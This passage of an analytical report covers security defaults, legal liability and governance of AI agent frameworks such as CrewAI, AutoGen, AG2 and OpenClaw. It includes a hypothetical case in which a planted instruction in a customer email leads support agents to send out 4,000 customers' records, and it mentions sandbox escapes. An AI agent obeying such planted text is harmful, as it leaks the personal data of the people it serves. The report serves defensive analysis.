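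In CrewAI's case, CERT/CC settled the question. It notified the company on 5 January 2026 and published its note 12 weeks later. It traced one of the four flaws to the code tool itself and the other three to "improper default configuration settings". It also changed the status of the two fall-back entries from "unknown" to "affected". The maintainers had accurately described what the software did, but CERT/CC's view was that the software shouldn't do it unless somebody asked.

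The smolagents maintainers had likewise warned that no local Python sandbox could be completely secure, but later escapes from their interpreter still received CVE numbers. The warning was correct, but people who relied on the interpreter's rules still needed to know which rule had failed and which release fixed it.

A CVE adds the behaviour to the databases that scanners and cautious customers check, so a maintainer can no longer deal with it in the documentation alone. It can't force a fix or decide who pays for the damage, and maintainers can dispute it. CrewAI eventually removed the tool whose fall-back it had defended. The published note probably contributed to the removal, although CrewAI doesn't say so.

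Until a fix was available, CERT/CC advised users in its note to remove or restrict the tool, limit the untrusted text their agents read and monitor whether Docker was running. The operator has to act first even when an outsider blames the default setting.

### When free software counts as commercial in the EU

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires manufacturers to sell products "with a secure by default configuration". This duty applies to a free agent framework only if its publisher supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity".

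A project is most obviously commercial when it charges for the software. The act's introductory recitals add other cases, such as using a free platform to earn money from other services, or requiring personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Sponsorship, regular releases, and development by a non-profit that spends all its surplus on non-profit aims don't make a project commercial.

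The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a company may sell one version of a program and give away a "community version" with almost the same code. The free version doesn't count as placed on the market, but the company still has lighter duties towards it. Selling optional support separately doesn't make free software commercial. This is more generous than the act's recitals, which treat paid support as a possible sign of commercial activity if the price exceeds the cost. The guidance isn't binding, but national authorities will use it as their reference point, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the act.

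Many agent frameworks are close to this line. A company that publishes a free library and sells a hosted platform for it could argue that the library is a community version. But if the library exists mainly to attract customers to the platform, an authority could decide that the company is monetising it. The licence is the same in both cases, so a builder can't tell from the repository which one applies, and may want to ask the company in writing whether it considers itself the manufacturer.

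### What stewards and manufacturers owe

The lighter duties belong to "open-source software stewards", a role the act created. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, gives foundations, non-profits and companies as examples. A single volunteer can't be a steward because the act limits the role to legal persons, and the act doesn't apply to volunteers who give software away.

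Under the European Union's act, a steward has no duty to make the software secure by default. It must keep a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of flaws. It must also cooperate with authorities and report flaws that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development. It faces no administrative fines.

A manufacturer must assess the product's risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit what attackers can reach, and provide security updates for as long as people are likely to use it, normally at least five years. Breaking these rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

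The act doesn't define a secure default for an agent, so the manufacturer has to work it out from a risk assessment that covers "reasonably foreseeable use", meaning use that is likely to follow from ordinary human behaviour. Leaving a setting unchanged is highly foreseeable. A manufacturer whose framework runs generated code on the host by default would therefore have to explain in the assessment why this is adequate, and a warning in the documentation probably wouldn't be enough.

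A "research prototype" label wouldn't necessarily help either. The act lets manufacturers release unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for a limited test period and with a visible notice. The intended purpose also depends on the promotional material, so a company can't easily advertise a framework for business use and then call it an experiment when something goes wrong.

If the framework isn't commercial, most of the responsibility moves to whoever builds a product with it. A builder who sells an application must exercise due diligence over its free components, for example by checking their history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases and running extra tests. The finished application has to meet the requirements as a whole, so the builder is responsible for any permissive default inherited from a free library. Published CVE numbers carry some legal weight,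 because a builder who ignored one would struggle to show due diligence. A builder who finds a flaw in a component must also report it to the maintainers and share any fix.

According to Orrick, software that people only use remotely generally falls outside the act because they don't install or run it. Variants that differ in their configuration count as separate products. A company that sells a framework with its own settings may therefore be responsible for those settings, even if it wrote none of the code.

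### Which duties already apply

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and fuller details within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour report for an incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties cover products that were already on the market before that date.

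Nearly everything else applies from 11 December 2027, including the duty to ship secure defaults. The article containing the stewards' duties isn't among those that apply earlier, so on a literal reading even their reporting begins only then. Products placed on the market before that date are exempt from the security requirements unless someone substantially modifies them. An update that adds a feature and raises the risk can count as such a modification, so the exemption may not last long for frameworks that add features every few weeks.

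EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, marks the act as changed. But the current consolidated version is dated 20 November 2024, the day the act was originally published, which suggests a correction rather than a later change of policy.

The act's definition of a vulnerability covers any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and makes no exception for documented behaviour. A default that lets planted text run commands seems to fit. A project can't exclude such a default by listing it as a non-vulnerability, so a builder may not be able to rely on that list. However, the act may not apply to a project that isn't commercial.

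### Product liability, the AI Act and licences

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products but doesn't by itself provide compensation for the people they harm. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, provides for some compensation. According to the Act's recitals, the directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products without proof of fault, and a lack of security updates can be enough to make a product unsafe.

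The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that puts such software into its own commercial product is still liable for that product. Only individuals can claim, so a business can't use the directive to recover its own losses. Claims can cover only injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally. A leak of personal data doesn't count as destroying it. The directive will therefore matter less for most failures of agent systems than its reputation suggests.

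The EU's AI Act applies even less to frameworks. Its main duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and providers of general-purpose models. An agent framework contains no model and has no particular purpose until a builder gives it one. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system normally have to help its provider comply, but the act exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. The duties fall on whoever turns the framework into a high-risk system. If that system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rules, provided its declaration of conformity covers them.

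Most of these frameworks use the MIT or Apache licence. Both provide the software "as is", without a warranty, and exclude the authors' liability for damage. These clauses are effective against a builder who downloads a library and later seeks compensation for lost time, but much less effective against people who never accepted the licence, such as the customers of a firm that runs the application. They can't remove duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the liability directive doesn't let manufacturers exclude claims by injured people. Many legal systems also don't enforce such clauses for deliberate harm or gross negligence. A contract for paid support or a hosted version has its own terms, which may give the builder more protection.

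### What NIST and OWASP recommend

Voluntary guidance matters more outside the EU and for anyone who wants to show that they took reasonable care. The *Secure Software Development Framework* (2022) from NIST, the US standards institute, includes secure default settings among its practices and assigns them to the software's producer. This supports the second view above, although the document was written for software in general.

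OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, addresses builders more directly. The 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications includes "excessive agency", giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The remedies include narrow tools and human approval for high-impact actions. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agentic applications, which covers planted goals, misused tools and unexpected code execution.

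Neither body can fine anyone, but a court or an insurer may well start with documents like these when asking what a competent builder would have done. A builder who departs from them should therefore record why.

### A support team that leaks customer data

Suppose a 15-person furniture shop in the EU hires an agency to automate its customer support. The agency uses a free framework from a company that also sells a hosted platform. The agency creates three agents to sort incoming email, look up orders and send replies, and installs them on the shop's server. By default, the framework's file-reading tool opens any path the model supplies. The documentation mentions an option that restricts the tool to one folder, but the agency doesn't set it.

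In November 2026, a stranger sends a complaint that contains a planted instruction. The agents find an export file with the names, addresses and orders of 4,000 customers and attach it to their reply. An employee notices two days later.

The shop decides why and how to use its customers' data, so under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) it has to protect that data adequately and can face claims for compensation. It can't defend itself by blaming the framework's default, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the agency. The shop isn't a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, because its customers send it emails and don't receive any software.

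The agency's responsibility depends first on its contract. If the contract requires a secure configuration, the agency has probably broken it. If the contract doesn't mention security, many legal systems still expect a professional to use reasonable care, and it is hard to defend ignoring a documented safety option when the system runs next to a folder of customer records. If the agency also maintains the system and can see customer data, the GDPR requires a written agreement covering that work.

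The agency may also be a manufacturer under the European Union's act, since it supplied software for the shop to run. If so, it already has to report the exploited weakness. Had it delivered the same system after 11 December 2027, it would also have to give the shop a secure default configuration. The act lets a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product, and a shop that signs such a clause without understanding it may give up its best argument. If the agency had kept the system on its own servers and given the shop only remote access, the act probably wouldn't apply to the agency.

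The framework company's only contract with the shop is the licence, which excludes the company's liability. If someone reports the incident and the company has a policy like OpenClaw's, it would probably close the report, because the agents used a permitted tool in a permitted way. An outside body might disagree, since one of the four flaws in CERT/CC's note on CrewAI was a tool that read files without checking their paths, which is almost the same default. The company's legal duty, if any, to report or fix the problem depends on whether the company is a manufacturer or a steward.

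The deadlines are short enough that the shop and the agency need to know them beforehand.

| Who | Whom they must tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Data-protection authority | Within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| Shop | Affected customers | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| Agency, if it handles the data for the shop | The shop | Without undue delay |
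| Agency, if it is a manufacturer | National response team and ENISA | Early warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix |
| Framework company, if it is a manufacturer | National response team and ENISA | The same deadlines, from when it learns of the exploitation |

A small agency that misses the 24-hour deadline is exempt from a fine for that, but the duty remains.

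The customers can complain to the authority and claim compensation from the shop. The liability directive gives them very little, because the leak didn't destroy their data. They couldn't see the setting and had no reason to ask about it.

The agency deserves most of the blame. It knew what was on the server, could read the documentation, and could have set the option in one line. The framework company deserves some too, because it could predict that builders would leave the option alone. The law currently reflects this poorly, because the shop has the clearest duties, although it probably understood the configuration least, and the company that chose the default may have almost none.

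If the framework company had released a safer default six months earlier, the blame would instead depend on who was supposed to install updates. Small firms often discover after an incident that nobody had that job. The shop and the agency could have settled this by attaching one page to their contract that listed each security setting, the chosen value and who chose it. The page would also name who installs updates and whom to call when an agent sends something strange.

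## Judging how a project is governed as it grows

The person in charge of updates can only install what the project releases. By choosing a framework, the furniture shop's agency came to depend on the project's maintainers, who will decide whether the file-reading tool can still open any path in later versions. A project's governance is the rules and habits that determine who makes these decisions, who pays for the work, and who takes over when someone leaves.

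Governance matters most for a project's defaults when a safer default would break existing applications. Someone has to make the change and accept the complaints, as Microsoft did when it began running AutoGen's generated code in a container by default. Someone also has to answer vulnerability reports and keep fixing old versions, because many operators won't move to a redesigned one. If strangers can publish extensions, someone has to check them. A project with good defaults today may have nobody to do this work next year.

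### What to ask, and where to look

| Question | Where to find the answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can merge code and publish a release? | Contributing guide, list of maintainers | No names, or one person with no deputy |
| Who owns the name and the package? | The package's page and its publishing account | The package and the code repository have different owners |
| Who pays the maintainers? | Announcements, sponsor lists | Nobody, or a single company with a rival product |
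| How does the project handle security reports? | Security policy, dated advisories | No private way to report a flaw |
| Who fixes old versions, and for how long? | Release notes, roadmap, notices at the top of the project page | A promise with no end date |
| Who checks extensions? | Marketplace rules | Anyone can publish and nobody reviews |

According to AG2's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers install libraries, volunteers from several organisations maintain the project. The page lists two administrators by name. It also shows that the files for version 1.3.4 have no provenance record, which would let users verify how the publisher built or uploaded them. A builder therefore can't use such a record to confirm that the files match the public code, though its absence doesn't mean anything is wrong with them.

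OpenClaw's contributing guide from March 2026 lists the project's maintainers by area and gives Peter Steinberger's role as "Benevolent Dictator", an old open-source term for a founder with the final say.

The number of contributors is a much weaker sign of who controls a project, and it is becoming easier to manipulate. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the maintainers describe people who copied other contributors' proposed changes. OpenClaw showed badges for the number of accepted changes, so each accepted copy made its submitter look more trustworthy. Some contributors had hundreds of automatically generated proposals open at once. The maintainers now give more weight to screenshots, tests and the contributor's conversation with the AI tool, which show whether anyone thought about the change.

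### How AutoGen became several projects

AutoGen began as a corporate research project. According to AG2's *Beyond AutoGen*, Qingyun Wu of Penn State and Chi Wang of Microsoft Research developed it with other academics and engineers. In September 2024, some of the creators parted ways with Microsoft and made their own copy of the code. Saplin (2024), in *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts*, recounts that they set up a separate organisation, AG2, in November. They kept the "autogen" and "pyautogen" packages on PyPI and the project's Discord chat.

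Microsoft told users that the ownership of pyautogen had changed "without our involvement" and that it could no longer publish the package. Many of its maintainers had also lost permission to read or post in the old chat, so a user who asked about a security setting there might not have reached them.

The two sides disagree about who can claim to continue the original AutoGen. AG2 says it does, led by AutoGen's original creators. Gagan Bansal, a Microsoft employee and the second author of the AutoGen paper, replied under Saplin's article that only some of the creators had left. Control of the package matters more to an adopter than this history, because whoever controls the package decides what the next upgrade installs.

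In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "autogen" keyword* listed 690,000 monthly downloads of pyautogen, when the package apparently still belonged to AG2. Microsoft later regained access, and by version 0.10.0, which pepy.tech's *pyautogen* dates to 15 July 2025, the package installed Microsoft's redesigned AutoGen. A builder who ran the same install command in early 2024, early 2025 and late 2025 would have received code from two organisations, and the last install would have had a different design. In *pyautogen*, Microsoft tells people who want the old design to pin the package to version 0.2.

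Microsoft's redesign, AutoGen 0.4, was separate from the split. Several Microsoft teams worked on it internally before making it public in October 2024. Microsoft promised to maintain both versions actively and had no plans to deprecate the original "anytime soon". That November, Marc Sweet, one of the architects of 0.4, objected to Saplin's phrase "community maintenance" because it implied that Microsoft was abandoning AutoGen, when its investment was growing.

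Less than a year later, AutoGen was in maintenance mode. Microsoft's project page now describes it as ["community managed going forward"]. Sweet may well have described the plans accurately at the time, but an employee's assurance doesn't commit a company to fund a project the following year, so adopters should give it limited weight.

The replacement, Microsoft Agent Framework, combines AutoGen with Semantic Kernel. Microsoft (2025) announced it on 1 October 2025, saying that developers wanted AutoGen's new ideas together with Semantic Kernel's stability. Version 1.0 followed on 3 April 2026. Microsoft promised to keep providing bug fixes and security patches for both older projects, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, although the headline suggests that they were finished.

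Microsoft fixed the two Semantic Kernel flaws it disclosed in May 2026, but AutoGen's record is less reassuring. On 26 March 2026, AutoGen's maintainers added a fix that limits which modules a configuration can make it load. However, a copy of the package listing from May still showed 0.7.5, released on 30 September 2025, as the newest version, so anyone who installed the package in the normal way would not have had the fix. A promise of security patches should cover packaged releases as well as changes to the code.

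AG2 has since replaced the original design too, so both sides of the split have now stopped developing the framework they disagreed about. AG2 began the move with version 0.12.0 on 17 April (AG2, 2026). According to AG2's *Release history*, version 1.0 took over the "ag2" package name, and the older framework became AG2 Classic, which gets only critical and security fixes. AG2 warns that the new version "is not a drop-in upgrade from Classic".

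| Project | Who runs it | Status | Package | Defaults it inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen 0.2 | Microsoft | Replaced by the redesign | pyautogen, pinned to 0.2 | The original ones, with a Docker container since 0.2.8 |
| AutoGen 0.4 and later | Microsoft, now "community managed" | Maintenance mode | autogen-agentchat | Few; the builder names where code runs |
| AG2 Classic | AG2's volunteers | Critical and security fixes only | autogen or ag2-classic | AutoGen 0.2's container and human-input settings |
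| AG2 1.0 and later | AG2's volunteers | Active | ag2 | None for running code; the builder must supply a sandbox |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Microsoft | Active | agent-framework | Not established for running code; unmarked tools run without approval |

The names are an obvious trap. The package called "autogen" isn't Microsoft's, while the one called "pyautogen" is Microsoft's again.

Moving between these projects can also change a default without anyone noticing. According to Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, the single-agent interface in Agent Framework is almost identical to AutoGen's, and Microsoft offers assistants that analyse existing code and write a migration plan (Microsoft, 2026). But an application that relied on a default has no line of code for that setting, so an assistant has nothing to translate. Before migrating, a builder should write every inherited security setting into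 the old application's code, then check each one in the new application.

### CrewAI, LangChain and their paid products

Investors' money lets a company pay maintainers, which a volunteer project often can't do. In return, the company has to earn revenue, usually by selling services around its free library. Newcomers are more likely to become customers if their first agent works immediately, which favours loose default settings, but large customers have security departments that ask detailed questions, which favours strict ones.

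CrewAI's record shows both pressures, but not where they came from. The company defended the convenient fallback from Docker, then deleted the whole tool after CERT/CC published its note. Its first statement to CERT/CC addressed only the two flaws related to running code. Its later statement addressed the flaws in file and web access, which affected many more tools.

LangChain also chose safety over backward compatibility when it tightened the defaults of its "load" function. These cases give little support to the suspicion that venture-backed companies always put convenience first.

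Paid products are more likely to affect where the company directs its attention. One sign of this is that LangChain's disclosure policy leaves out packages below a download threshold. It is also worth checking whether any protection the application needs, such as a log of agent actions, exists only in a paid edition, and whether security fixes reach the free edition at the same time as the paid one. If they arrive later, users of the free edition remain exposed after paying customers have been patched.

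### The OpenClaw Foundation and the Agentic AI Foundation

Foundations promise that a project will outlast any one company's interests. Steinberger announced on 14 February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over stewardship of OpenClaw. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had already contributed projects to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation formed on 9 December 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), its first projects were MCP, Goose and AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions.

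| | OpenClaw Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | US non-profit, 501(c)(3) | Foundation under the Linux Foundation |
| Charter | Not included in its announcement | Not established; rules for individual projects still to come in February 2026 |
| Board | No list in its announcement | Members' representatives, chaired by David Nalley of Amazon Web Services |
| Funding | Donors, including the University of Michigan and OpenAI | Members in three paid tiers, 146 in February 2026 |
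| Power over releases | Steinberger has the final say | Not described for Goose |

OpenClaw compares the new foundation to the neutral bodies behind Linux and Apache in its announcement, and states that "Peter [Steinberger] keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Board member Dave Morin explained the arrangement in March, and This Week in Startups' *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future (w/Dave Morin)* (2026) also describes Steinberger as keeping control of the project's direction.

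The foundation provides resources that OpenClaw lacked. It has hired ten full-time staff, six of them engineers, and promises to keep the MIT licence. Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to security, stability and the ClawHub marketplace. According to an earlier copy of its security policy, OpenClaw had a security lead but no budget to pay for security reports, so it relied heavily on goodwill.

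Outsiders can't verify that the foundation makes OpenClaw independent of OpenAI. OpenAI employs Steinberger, who makes the project's decisions, gives the foundation money, and has a team led by Steinberger that works on shared product improvements. OpenAI has committed to keeping the project open and independent, but adopters would have better grounds for confidence if the foundation published a charter stating who could overrule Steinberger and who would replace him. The foundation reportedly has a charter and a technical steering committee already, so it may only need to make them public.

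The Agentic AI Foundation spreads power more widely. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a Technical Committee with one representative from each of the eight top-tier "Platinum" members. It meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch the recordings. Seven working groups cover subjects such as security, identity and regulation. No company can decide alone, but committee seats come with the most expensive membership, and many members sell agent products.

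The committee's described job is to set requirements for new projects and review proposals, which doesn't clearly extend to deciding whether Goose asks before it deletes a file. Nalley wrote in February that formal governance models "will define" how Goose, MCP and AGENTS.md handle changes and contributions. An adopter of Goose should look for the finished governance model and check, in particular, who can publish a release and whether the foundation can block one.

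### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, the company that publishes smolagents. The purchase may not be complete, so adopters should check the companies' announcements to see whether Nvidia has taken control.

The sale doesn't change copies of smolagents already installed, and the open licence on released code remains valid. The sale could change who pays the maintainers, which account publishes the package, and who answers security reports. A new owner could also prefer a particular sandbox. Nvidia already packages OpenClaw with its own models and a secure runtime as NemoClaw. If it did something similar for smolagents, users could get a safer default than the restricted interpreter, though it might work best on Nvidia's products.

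None of this is a reason to leave smolagents now. Builders can pin the version, save the current security policy and list of maintainers, and check whether either has changed after the first release under the new owner. I would be more worried if the maintainers who wrote the warnings about the interpreter left than if the documentation were rebranded.

### How long projects took to respond

Response times are among the few parts of governance that outsiders can measure, but projects rarely publish all the necessary dates. Of the cases below, only CERT/CC's CrewAI note gives the date the company heard about the problem.

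| Project and flaw | Found or reported | Public | Fix | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, the four flaws in CERT/CC's note | Company notified 5 January 2026 | Note published 30 March 2026 | Company stated on 20 May that all were fixed | 84 days to the note, 135 to the statement |
| OpenClaw, flaw found by DepthFirst | Late January 2026 | By 4 February 2026 | Probably version 2026.1.29, 30 January | Days |
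| smolagents, escape through special attributes | Not established | September 2025 | Version 1.21.0, which NVD called incomplete in March 2026 | About six months between the two public entries |
| CrewAI, missing path check in the file writer | Not established | 27 August 2026 | Probably version 1.11.1, 23 March 2026 | Fix about 157 days before the entry |

CrewAI took more than 84 days, but no more than 135, to release the full set of fixes. CERT/CC found no complete patch for all four flaws when it published its note at 84 days, and the company's statement at 135 days refers to releases that already existed. CERT/CC dates the first public information about the flaws to 26 March, four days before its note. For at least part of the next eight weeks, attackers could read about the flaws while some users had no complete fix.

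The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) dates DepthFirst's discovery of a flaw to late January. This was probably the flaw that let a malicious link steal a login token, which OpenClaw fixed at the end of that month. If so, the project responded very quickly, which is possible when a founder can approve a release alone. But many of the installations that SecurityScorecard found in February still showed one of the project's older names, so the fast release had not protected their owners.

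The smolagents row shows why the date of the first fix can be misleading. A project that takes three weeks to remove the cause of a flaw may serve its users better than one that blocks a single example of it overnight.

These cases are too different to be used to rank the projects. CrewAI had to change many tools, which is far more work than correcting one login step. The table is more useful as a model for an adopter's own record. An adopter would learn more about a project's maintainers from five of its dated advisories, with the time to a packaged fix for each, than from one incident at each of five projects.

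### Less time between disclosure and attack

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and wait for a fix before publishing details. This waiting period, called an embargo, works only if outsiders can't find the flaw another way. In open-source projects they often can, because maintainers discuss and store their changes where anyone can read them. For example, a new check on file paths shows where the old version had none.

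Until recently, turning such a clue into a working attack took skill and time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (October 2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now do much of this work. He concludes that embargoes now protect users less and that projects need to produce patches and releases faster.

The argument would apply to two of the cases above. AutoGen's fix of March 2026 was visible in the code for weeks while the package index offered only the old release. CrewAI's path check was public five months before the catalogue entry that would have alerted most operators. Neither case is evidence that anyone attacked during the gap, but anyone comparing the old and new code could have seen what the maintainers had changed.

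Madhavapeddy's remedy would require volunteers to prepare a fix privately, test it, and publish the code and the package together, sometimes with only hours of warning. AI tools are also adding to their other work, which leaves less time for emergencies. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that they faced thousands of proposed changes and issues, and one described colleagues announcing in the chat that they were taking a few hours off.

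OpenClaw's maintainers also use AI to review proposed changes, and OpenAI has supplied a security tool for the project. A funded project can probably use such help more easily than a volunteer who has to pay for the model, check its findings and still release the fix. To limit poor reports, OpenClaw requires anyone reporting a problem to demonstrate its impact and suggest a remedy. This saves the maintainers time, but it may discourage someone who has noticed a real problem and can't explain its cause.

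Faster releases create a problem for operators too. The University of Toronto's notice, written after attackers compromised several JavaScript packages, advises turning off automatic downloads and reviewing packages before using them. This protects against malicious updates but delays genuine security fixes. Projects can make the choice easier by releasing security fixes separately from new features, so operators have only a few changed lines to review. AG2 Classic's maintenance mode can help, since the code should change very little between fixes.

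Builders can also rely less on a quick response to security flaws by isolating generated code and limiting what each tool can do. Restrictive defaults protect people who have never heard of a flaw in the same way, and the case for them is stronger if attackers now need less time to exploit one.

### Do foundations produce safer defaults?

Supporters of foundations reasonably argue that a foundation doesn't need to turn newcomers into paying customers, can employ people for dull security work, and can take a longer view than a company preparing for its next investment round. If these advantages improved safety, a project's defaults should get stricter after a foundation takes over, or at least be stricter than those of comparable company projects.

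OpenClaw doesn't fit the theory well. It removed its no-login mode on 30 January, two weeks before Steinberger announced the foundation. By version 2.0 in August, the foundation had full-time staff and major donors, but the sandbox was still off by default. Steinberger told GitHub that it was hard to balance convenience with a safe enough default, and the maintainers had received complaints when they tightened workspace restrictions. A non-profit can lose users by annoying them, just as a company can, and a project that wants to bring personal AI to everyone has good reason to avoid that.

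Goose doesn't show whether joining a foundation affects a project's default safety settings. Goose's governance rules were unfinished in February, and a fair test would need a dated record of its defaults before and after it joined the Agentic AI Foundation.

The projects without foundations vary just as much. Microsoft's AutoGen first failed closed, but its redesign added a helper function that fails open. AG2, which relies on volunteers, was also redesigned and now requires the builder to supply a sandbox. Both redesigns gave maintainers a chance to reconsider their defaults without preserving every old behaviour.

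These cases show that having a foundation does not by itself make a project's defaults safe. They don't rule out a smaller benefit, because OpenClaw might have been worse without its foundation, and a personal assistant has different requirements from a programming library. The argument for foundations is stronger on continuity. If a neutral body had owned the pyautogen package in 2024, neither side of the split could have changed what the other's users installed. That body could also have kept a shared security contact as the two teams separated.

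An adopter choosing between two frameworks should read the release notes for their last few breaking changes before looking at each project's legal form. The notes show whether the maintainers have ever made users change working code for security, how much warning they gave, and whether they later reversed the decision. A project with no such change may have had sound defaults from the start, though that would be unusual in software this young.
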